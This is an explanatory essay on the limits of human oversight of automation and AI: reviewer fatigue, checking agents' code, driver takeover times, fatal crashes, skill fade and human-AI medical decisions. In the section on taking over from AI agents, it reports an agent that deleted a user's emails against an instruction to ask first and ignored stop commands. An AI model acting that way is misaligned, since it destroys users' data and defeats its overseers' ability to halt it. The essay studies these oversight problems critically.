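| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This result comes from a model, not a study of people, and it follows from the shape Turan chose for the fatigue curve. The percentages also would not apply to ordinary work, because Turan picked difficult cases and classed 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous.

Anthropic's experiment is a partial check on the curve. Its testers lost about 70% of their catch rate over a session, close to the simulated reviewer's 80%. But they started at 17%, below where the simulated reviewer ends up. If real reviewers resemble the testers, a company that finds the ideal number of prompts will still miss most of the dangerous actions, and it would gain more by making each prompt easier to judge.

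It is also not entirely clear what a reviewer should refuse. Turan had an AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and they agreed only moderately about which of the 125 actions were safe. The cautious reviewer called 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Real people might agree more or less than this, but a catch rate always depends on someone's judgment of which actions were dangerous.

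### Checking the wrong thing

Some people know that they are not checking an AI's work properly. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026). Several said they checked less when they were in a hurry or when a task did not matter much. One described examining an AI's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others realised only afterwards, one of them when an AI cited an article that did not exist.

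The researchers followed up with an experiment because twelve people's memories of their own lapses cannot show how common those lapses are. Thirty-six people, most of them intermediate programmers, each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the supplied tests did not detect. The instructions warned everyone that these tests covered only basic functions.

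People fixed 28 of the 71 hidden mistakes, or 39%, and were no less confident when they failed. In 34 of the 43 cases where a mistake survived, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5, so an employer would have learned very little by asking them whether they had checked the work properly.

In 65 of the 71 cases, they did some checking beyond running the required tests, such as trying an example or asking the agent to look again. But their checks produced evidence that could have exposed the mistake in only 35 cases, and in five of those they did not realise what the evidence meant. One task was to total a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be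 zero.

This failure differs from the one Mackworth studied because the people were awake and trying. They needed to know where to look to find the mistake, and the better programmers more often knew. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden mistakes and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people, respectively. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

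The experiment also tested whether a visible failure makes people more careful. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came directly after a task in which the agent's code had plainly failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as no more than suggestive evidence that one success is enough to restore misplaced trust. Overall, people were about equally likely to fix a hidden mistake whether or not they had already seen the agent fail.

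## Whether people can take back control in time

Someone who notices an automated system going wrong still has to work out what is happening and correct it. A driver may have two seconds to do this, while a person supervising an AI agent may have an hour. Extra time helps, but people have also failed when they had minutes to respond.

### Four steps in a handoff

Suppose a car is steering itself along a motorway and a lorry has broken down in its lane. The driver has to do four things:

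- **Notice.** The driver sees the lorry, or the car gives an alert.
- **Understand.** The driver realises that the lorry is not moving and that the car is not going to brake.
- **Decide.** The driver chooses between braking and changing lanes, which depends on what is in the next lane.
- **Act.** The driver brakes hard enough, or steers without losing control.

A driver who is reading a message may not notice a lorry stopped ahead. Another driver may see its lights but assume it is moving. Someone who understands the danger can still swerve into a car they had not checked for, or rightly decide to brake but press the pedal too gently. A delay in noticing the lorry, understanding the danger or deciding what to do leaves less time for the steps that follow.

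People also skip steps. For instance, they may brake when an alarm sounds and work out the reason afterwards, which is fine if braking happens to be the right response.

### Why a supervisor is badly placed to take over

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* is about industrial plants that ran automatically until something went wrong and an operator had to step in. An operator who controls a plant by hand every day can move it to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, but one who has only watched for months may overcorrect and make the plant swing back and forth around the target. The operator then can't easily tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from their own corrections.

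Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that those who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. In an emergency, a supervisor has to act without that preparation. The plant is also likely to behave strangely, so the job needs more skill than usual at a time when the operator has less.

The most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least practice. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant manually for a short period in every shift, or train in a simulator. In her view, a plant should shut down automatically if doing so is simple and cheap. If a failure could develop within seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot build one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

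Bainbridge's paper is mostly argument, but Endsley and Kiris tested part of it in 1995. They gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists. When the program failed, people who had relied on it more took longer to decide by themselves. They also had poorer situation awareness. They could still report the basic facts but understood less of what those facts meant.

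People can lose track of a situation when an automated system makes the decisions, which researchers call being out of the loop. In an experiment by Endsley and Kiris, people who kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was that people had gone from working through the information to passively receiving it. The experiment was too short for anyone's skills to fade, so people can lose awareness even while their skills are intact.

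### How many seconds drivers need

*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long drivers took to resume control when there was no emergency. In a simulator, 26 drivers travelled at 70 mph, either watching the system or reading a newspaper, until the car asked them to take over. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At that speed, a car travels about 60 metres during the fastest response and about 800 during the slowest. Drivers were slower and less predictable when they were reading.

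Some drivers may have been slow only because they finished reading a paragraph first. But the requests to take over came every 30 to 45 seconds, so these drivers had far more reason to expect one than a driver who has gone weeks without a problem.

Most other experiments have produced shorter times. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds with a mean of 2.72. The slowest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry.

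Drivers took back control faster when the situation was urgent and when the alert made a sound or vibrated. They were also faster if they had already experienced one takeover in the same experiment. They were slower if they were holding a device or doing something that required them to look away. Age had no consistent effect.

The 2.72-second figure is a poor basis for design because it is an average of averages, and most of the people measured were in simulators. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individuals could have taken much longer, and that collisions come from these outliers. A warning that gives the average driver just enough time will be too late for many others.

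At 74.7 mph, the speed of a Ford in one of the fatal crashes described below, a few seconds cover a lot of road:

| Time | Distance at 74.7 mph | What the time represents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 7 metres | The shortest glance at the road that reset the Ford's distraction timer |
| 2.72 seconds | 91 metres | The mean takeover time in the 129 studies |
| 5 seconds | 167 metres | How long the Ford let a driver look away before giving an alert |
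| 7 seconds | 234 metres | A common warning time in experiments |
| 25.7 seconds | 858 metres | The slowest takeover that Eriksson and Stanton recorded |

### From touching the controls to driving well

Studies of how quickly drivers take back control usually measure the time until the driver's first deliberate action. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, describes the usual thresholds as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. A driver can do either without knowing what is in the next lane.

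Drivers may take longer to understand the traffic around them than to take hold of the wheel. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* describes an experiment in which people watched videos of a three-lane road and then reproduced the layout of the traffic. They needed between 7 and 20 seconds of video to do this, and 20 seconds or more to judge how fast the other cars were going relative to their own. So a driver could have both hands on the wheel within three seconds and still have a poor understanding of the traffic for some time afterwards.

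*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* uses the term "stabilisation" for the return to normal driving. It cites one study in which some drivers braked but did nothing else to avoid a collision. Other researchers found situations in which drivers had almost no chance of stabilising the car, and recommended that the car then stop by itself without requesting a takeover.

*Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* puts the requirement into a formula. The driver needs time to react, to take hold of the controls and to stabilise the car. The time available is:

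time available = (distance to the hazard − minimum safe distance) ÷ speed

If a car at 70 mph detects a blocked lane 250 metres ahead and must stay at least 30 metres from it, the driver has about seven seconds to take over. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that this is too short for many drivers. In the studies they compared, the recommended warning times averaged about six seconds longer than the takeover times. That difference is only a rough guide to how much extra time drivers need, because the experiments used different people, speeds and hazards.

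A very early warning can also cause trouble, because drivers may take it for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore want cars to predict how long each driver will need and add a margin. This is sensible, but a car cannot warn the driver about a problem it has not detected. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests in which two real cars alerted the driver only about half a second before they left their lane, too late for a prediction of the driver's response time to help.

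### Air France 447: four minutes without a diagnosis

After the autopilot disconnected on Air France Flight 447 at 35,000 feet, the crew had almost four and a half minutes before the aircraft hit the Atlantic. France's air accident investigators described how the crew used that time in their 2012 final report.

The pilots noticed the disconnection at once, and one announced that he had the controls. The iced-up speed sensors gave valid readings again within about a minute. But the pilot had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft had climbed until it stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. According to the investigators, the crew never recognised the stall and so never tried to recover from it.

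The captain returned from a rest break about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. By then the aircraft was falling fast, and he had to understand a situation he had not seen develop. The two co-pilots had never practised flying by hand at high altitude or dealing with unreliable speed readings there. More warning time would probably not have saved this flight unless it had also helped the crew recognise the stall.

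### Tempe: an alert 0.2 seconds before impact

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 gave its operator almost no time to react after the alert. The US safety board reported in 2019 that the sensors had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle, and never predicted their path correctly.

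The software predicted the collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency response so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms. The alert therefore sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than four metres away.

The operator had looked down for about five seconds and looked up about one second before the impact. They turned the wheel just before the car hit the pedestrian and braked afterwards. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, but they would have had to notice the pedestrian without help from the car. A few months earlier, Uber had stopped putting a second employee in its test cars, and its managers rarely checked whether the remaining operators were watching the road.

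### Two BlueCruise crashes

In early 2024 two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, hit stopped cars at night and killed three people. The NTSB found no braking or evasive steering by the driver or the car before either crash.

The first crash was in San Antonio on 24 February. The road was straight and lit, and the stopped Honda was in view for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. The driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. During the last five seconds, their eyes moved like this:

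| Where the driver looked | Duration |
|---|---|
| Screen | 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Screen | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Screen | 1.0 second |
| Road | 0.2 seconds |

The monitoring system classed this driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence. Its five-second limit applied only to looking away without a break, and a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds usually restarted the count. In principle, a driver could repeatedly look at the screen for 4.8 seconds and glance up for 0.2 seconds, spending 96% of the time looking away without ever getting an alert.

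Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has a stricter test. To earn its top ratings, a car must also detect when short glances away add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver looked away for between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds, so a system that met this test should have given a warning. But that might not have been enough, because BlueCruise had already alerted the driver twice, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and the driver had looked back at the screen.

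Alcohol may have played a part in San Antonio too, but there it was the driver of the stopped car, a Honda, whose blood alcohol was probably nearly four times the legal limit. That might explain why the Honda had stopped in the middle lane.

In the Philadelphia crash, on 3 March, the Ford's driver was the one who had been drinking. NTSB estimated their blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, against a legal limit of 0.08, and thought cannabis might have made the impairment worse. The Ford was travelling at about 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. At that speed the stopped car could have been in view for about five seconds, compared with nearly eight at the limit. Another car that swerved around the stopped car at the last moment probably left the driver even less time.

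The monitoring system recorded the Philadelphia driver's eyes as on the road throughout the last five seconds. A photograph from the car's camera showed what was probably a phone, held at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators put someone in the same position and had them look at a phone, the system again classed them as watching the road.

The NTSB blamed overreliance on automation, among other causes, in both crashes. That finding is well supported in San Antonio, where the driver was sober and understood the system. In Philadelphia, the role of overreliance is harder to separate from that of alcohol and speed, since drunk drivers also hit stopped cars when driving by hand. BlueCruise made the speeding easier, because Ford let drivers use it without the feature that adjusts the car's speed to the limit.

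Even late braking could have made serious injury much less likely. The NTSB cites research in which the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end crash was about 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph. It calculated that emergency braking that began 146 feet from the Honda could have cut the speed from 74 to 39 mph. A US rule that takes effect for most new cars in September 2029 will require automatic braking to engage at these speeds, which would provide a backup when the driver fails to act.

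### Whether partial automation reduces crashes

Accident reports cannot show how often supervision works, because a driver who sees a stopped car and brakes in time never appears in one. Two crashes also cannot show whether the same drivers would have been safer without BlueCruise.

Differences in manufacturers' crash totals may reflect how companies find out about crashes more than how safe their cars are. US manufacturers must report certain crashes that happen while a Level 2 system is on or within 30 seconds of its use. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes, about 85% of the total, while nine manufacturers reported fewer than ten each. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum.

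A better comparison is between similar cars with and without partial automation, which IIHS made in 2024 using Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. According to NTSB, the cars with partial automation did not have lower crash rates than those with only crash-avoidance features, after allowing for differences such as headlight quality. IIHS concluded that partial automation was a convenience and not a safety feature.

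This is the most useful evidence here, though it covers two manufacturers and fairly old systems. Owners may also drive by hand most of the time, which would hide a modest effect in either direction. A lack of benefit doesn't prove harm, but it is disappointing for a system meant to combine a machine's steadiness with a person's judgement. By contrast, collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, which leave the driver in control, have reduced crashes.

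A system's design seems to affect how much drivers supervise it. In a survey of owners of three makes of car, 12% to 52% were comfortable treating their system as fully self-driving, depending on the make. Other research that the NTSB cites found that drivers stayed more engaged when the system let them share the steering. Such systems keep the car less precisely in the centre of its lane, and a driver who can feel this is less likely to rely on the system completely.

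### Skills that fade

The person taking over must also still be able to do the job. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed.

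Physical skill can suffer as well. In a 2016 study by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann, 126 airline pilots each flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. The two results are compatible, since a pilot can be less precise and still fly safely. But neither study followed the same pilots over several years, so neither measured the loss directly.

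The best-known medical evidence is a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. The researchers tested how well doctors at four Polish centres performed colonoscopies without AI after getting used to a system that highlights possible growths on the screen. They measured the share of examinations that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

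| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, in the three months before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, in the three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, in the three months after | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the AI caused this, doctors who got used to it were missing adenomas they would have found before.

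However, the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Critics pointed out that the centres did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. The detection rate with AI was also lower than the rate before AI was introduced. That gap is small enough to be chance, but doctors becoming worse at working alone would not explain it. The patients may also have differed between the two periods.

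Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over 2,000 examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the AI's highlights and searched the screen less actively, a habit they could probably break faster than they could regain a lost skill. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI for a year, and then tested all of them without it, would help distinguish these explanations.

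### Taking over from an AI agent

Even when an agent can wait for a person, that person may have to take over a long task without knowing what state it is in. Suppose the online shop's coding agent spends three hours moving customer records to a new database, then stops with an error 60% of the way through. To finish the job, the developer needs to know which records have moved, whether customers have placed orders in the meantime, and why the agent changed the format of the addresses.

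The agent's log may contain all of this, spread over 400 commands. Reading it serves the same purpose as the half hour that Bainbridge's operators spent in the control room before their shift, but the shop may be unable to take orders while the developer reads. The agent could help by working in batches that are safe to leave unfinished, and by keeping a short record of what it has done, what remains and how to undo it. The developer would still need to check that record against the database, since an agent that has misunderstood the problem will probably describe it wrongly too.

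The person may also try to stop the agent too late. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described an agent called OpenClaw that began deleting emails despite an instruction to ask first. Messages from Yue's phone telling it to stop had no effect, so Yue ran to the computer to shut it down. Yue understood the problem and knew what to do, but had no working control within reach.

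In a costlier case, a faulty update to ordinary trading software at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, sent millions of unintended orders to the market on 1 August 2012. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, according to a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The system had sent automated emails about the error before trading opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff were able to intervene but did not yet understand the fault. They tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which caused those servers to send faulty orders too.

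The cost of a late stop depends on how fast the system acts. If a shop's AI agent wrongly issues two £50 refunds a second, and a developer takes 90 seconds to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and stop the agent, the shop loses £9,000. If the payment tool allows only 20 refunds a minute, the shop loses £1,500 in the same time. Without that limit, the developer would have to stop the agent within 15 seconds to keep the loss to £1,500, which is unrealistic for someone who was doing other work.

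In well over a hundred studies, researchers have timed drivers taking back control from automated cars, but comparable experiments with AI agents are hard to find. The blog essay *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's argument to people who monitor agents but offers no measurements.

In an experiment published in January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it 67%, and the largest gap was in debugging. The assistant was a chatbot and the quiz followed soon after the task, so the result is weak evidence about experienced developers who supervise agents for years. But a developer who takes over a failed job from an agent has to do a lot of debugging, and the group with AI had learned less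 of it in the first place.

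## Whether human review improves on the machine's decision

An alert reviewer with plenty of time can still do harm by overruling the machine when it is right. Whether review helps therefore depends on how often reviewers correct the machine's mistakes and how often they overrule its correct decisions. Many studies of AI assistance measure neither. They test whether AI helps people by only comparing people who have it with people who don't, so they can't show whether human review improves on the AI's decisions.

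### Two comparisons

Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 requests for repeat prescriptions, and an expert panel later works out the right answer to each one. These results are invented:

| Who decides | Right decisions | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | 900 | 100 |
| Physician reviewing the AI | 940 | 60 |
| AI alone | 950 | 50 |

When reviewing the AI's decisions, the physician corrects 20 of its 50 mistakes but wrongly overrules 30 of its 950 good decisions, leaving 60 errors. A study that didn't measure the AI alone would correctly report that AI cut the physician's errors from 100 to 60, but would not show that the AI would have made only 50 by itself.

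A short formula describes the trade-off. Let A be the AI's accuracy, c the share of its mistakes that the reviewer corrects, and o the share of its good decisions that the reviewer spoils:

accuracy with review = A + c(1 − A) − oA

Review raises accuracy only if c ÷ o is greater than A ÷ (1 − A), where c is the share of the AI's mistakes that the reviewer corrects, o is the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer spoils, and A is the AI's accuracy. This AI is right 95% of the time, so c would have to be more than 19 times o. The physician corrects 40% of its mistakes and spoils about 3.2% of its correct decisions, a ratio of less than 13, so review lowers accuracy. The same physician would raise the accuracy of an AI that is right 80% of the time to about 85%, but would lower the accuracy of one that is right 99% of the time to about 96%. A reviewer who improves on a weaker AI can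 therefore make a better one less accurate, even if c and o stay the same.

The formula counts every error equally, but a clinic might not want to. If the AI's 50 mistakes were all unsafe renewals, and the physician's 30 mistaken refusals each delayed a prescription by a day, the review would prevent 20 unsafe renewals and cause 30 short delays, a tradeoff many clinics would accept.

### What 106 experiments found

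*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect of −0.23 means a loss of 2.3 points.

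| Comparison | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

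In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, for example when judging whether a hotel review was fake. Creation tasks were open-ended, such as writing a text or making an image. The gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, since it comes from only 34 of the 370 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

Whether the person or the AI was better alone made the largest difference. One set of experiments used the same screen layout for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in the two below:

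| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but identifying birds and spotting fake hotel reviews also differ in how much a person can check. Someone who doubts the AI's answer about a bird can look at the beak again, while a hotel review offers very little evidence of whether it is fake.

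The comparison with the better of the two is demanding, because the researchers knew afterwards which had done better, while a clinic has to choose beforehand. The result also applies mainly to systems in which the AI gives advice and a person makes the final decision, which made up more than 95% of those studied. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance.

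### Whether generative AI has changed the result

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI that classify or predict. The same researchers have since built a successor that covers generative AI and updates itself as new studies appear. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to find the studies, read them and extract the numbers. By October 2026 the analysis covered 1,955 results from 420 papers.

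Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most of the experiments didn't test the AI alone. Without outlying experiments, it shrinks to −0.20. The two analyses cover different tasks and their confidence intervals overlap, so the comparison doesn't show that teams have got worse since 2024.

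Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Explanations from the AI were also associated with larger gains over the person working alone, although explanations had made no significant difference in 2024. These findings are exploratory, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways.

The automated method may have introduced errors. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI agent checked another 30. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so many probably tested models that are now well behind the best.

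### Doctors with GPT-4

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 US physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Both groups could use their normal reference sources, and each physician had an hour for up to six cases. Graders who did not know who had used GPT-4 scored both the reasoning and the diagnosis.

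The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%, using a prompt that the researchers had refined beforehand, yet access to it hardly helped the physicians. They may have asked it poor questions or dismissed right answers that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test these explanations.

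Goh and colleagues warned against using the result to justify diagnosis without a physician. Clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts in each case, which is a large part of the work with a real patient. The 92% also came from only three attempts at six cases.

Later trials were more encouraging. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided what to do next for patients in five written cases, and those who used GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those who didn't. GPT-4 alone did about as well as the physicians who used it.

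Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, then changed how the physician and the AI worked together. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse the case separately, list where it agreed and disagreed with the physician, and criticise both sets of diagnoses. Seventy physicians worked on cases from the earlier diagnosis trial. Some saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and others gave their own first.

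| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physician with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The AI's lead over the physicians who used it was small enough to be due to chance. The new instructions probably explain why results were better than in the first trial, since the cases and the underlying model were similar, but nobody randomly assigned physicians to the old or new version. The 75% also comes from the answers the physician-first group wrote before consulting the AI, so some of their improvement could have come from looking at the case a second time.

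Among the physician-first cases, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. The AI helped about four times as often as it hurt. A hospital would still need to know what happened in the 12 cases that got worse, because one missed emergency could outweigh several slightly better test orders.

Evidence from other studies is thin. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible studies up to June 2025. Two of them showed an average gain of about 5 points in combined scores for diagnosis and treatment, but plausible results in a new setting ranged from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that newer models helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help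 specialists.

The trade magazine Medical Economics has reported the stronger conclusion that once AI alone is reliably better than physicians alone, adding a physician tends to make outcomes worse. The 2024 meta-analysis supports this for scores on experimental tasks, but it is weak evidence about patients' outcomes because few of the experiments followed patients. In the later GPT-4 trials, physicians working with the AI did about as well as the AI alone.

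### Warnings during real visits

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) describes a study that tested AI with real patients at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. The software, AI Consult, used an OpenAI model to check the clinician's notes at several points in a visit. It showed green if it found no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a possible serious error. Clinicians had to look at a red warning before continuing, but they still made the decision.

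The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where clinicians were randomly assigned to work with or without AI Consult. In a sample of records graded by independent physicians, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

This is the first of the two comparisons, person plus AI against person alone. The study did not test the AI treating patients on its own, which would have been hard because the AI worked from a clinician's notes. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to report later that they felt no better. The graders relied on written records, so part of the improvement could reflect more complete notes. OpenAI helped run the study.

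Penda had to work at getting clinicians to use the warnings. Managers and colleagues encouraged clinicians to use them, and the team adjusted the thresholds to reduce unnecessary alerts. Over time, clinicians with the software ended fewer visits with a red warning unresolved. A clinic that installed the software without these efforts might see a smaller benefit.

### Why clinicians override conventional alerts

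Hospitals have used simpler automatic warnings for decades, and clinicians dismiss most of them. In 2006, van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the research on drug safety alerts and found override rates of 49% to 96%. In a 2009 study of more than 230,000 alerts in three US states, Isaac and colleagues found that clinicians accepted 9% of drug interaction warnings and 23% of allergy warnings. The clinicians accepted the most severe interaction warnings only slightly more often than the mild ones.

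Overriding an alert can be the right decision. The patient may have taken both drugs together for years without trouble, or the record may list an upset stomach as an allergy. In a 2014 study of outpatient prescribing by Nanji and colleagues, clinicians overrode about 53% of alerts. Reviewers judged about half of the overrides in a sample appropriate. The share was 92% for allergy warnings but only 12% for advice about patients with poor kidney function. A hospital therefore cannot tell from its override rate alone whether the overrides are appropriate.

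Poor alerts also make good ones easier to miss. Ancker and colleagues found in 2017 that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one in the same visit, though clinicians who get more reminders may also be treating more complicated patients. Something similar happens with approval prompts in coding.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which produced alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Across 38,455 hospital stays, about 88% of the alerts were false, and the model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. A physician who ignored every alert would usually have been right, but would have lost the benefit of the few correct ones.

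### When the AI's advice is wrong

Automation bias can take two forms: following wrong advice, and overlooking a problem because the system did not flag it. Overriding too many alerts is the opposite mistake. The same clinician can make both mistakes in one day, ignoring an alarm because it goes off too often and later accepting a wrong diagnosis that the system presented with high confidence.

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale. They were shown suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had written them. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

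| Radiologists | Right when the advice was right | Right when the advice was wrong | Overall, for the 40 test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | About 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | About 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | About 71% |

The last column is a rough calculation from the other two. The supposed AI was right in 28 of the 40 cases, or 70%. The very experienced radiologists did about as well as if they had copied every suggestion, and the others did worse. Wrong advice misled them, but they also rejected about a fifth of the right advice. Telling them to trust the AI less would probably have made them follow less of the wrong advice but also reject more of the right advice.

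This would happen less often in a clinic, where screening software is wrong much less often than the experiment's 12 times in 40 and patients depend on the answers. The experiment also gives little evidence of how the same radiologists would have done unaided.

In a smaller experiment, ten British radiologists and other trained readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI had missed fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. A missing prompt can therefore mislead readers even though it gives them nothing to disagree with.

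Warning people about the problem may not be enough. Sánchez also describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the effect without removing it. In another experiment, the same wrong advice was about as harmful when physicians thought it came from a human expert, so some of what looks like automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice.

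### Letting AI decide how many radiologists look

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. In the MASAI trial, AI software gave each scan a risk score, sent those with the highest scores to two radiologists and the rest to one, and marked suspicious areas for them. About 90% of scans went to one radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

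The trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this arrangement or to standard reading. Healio's *AI-supported breast cancer screening increases detection rate, reduces workload* (2025) gives the numbers of cancers and recalls. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which add interval cancers, meaning those that appeared in the two years after a clear screening or before the next one. These are a good test of what screening missed.

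| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers per woman screened, while radiologists did 44% less reading. Almost the same number of women who did not have cancer were recalled, 772 with AI and 765 without AI.

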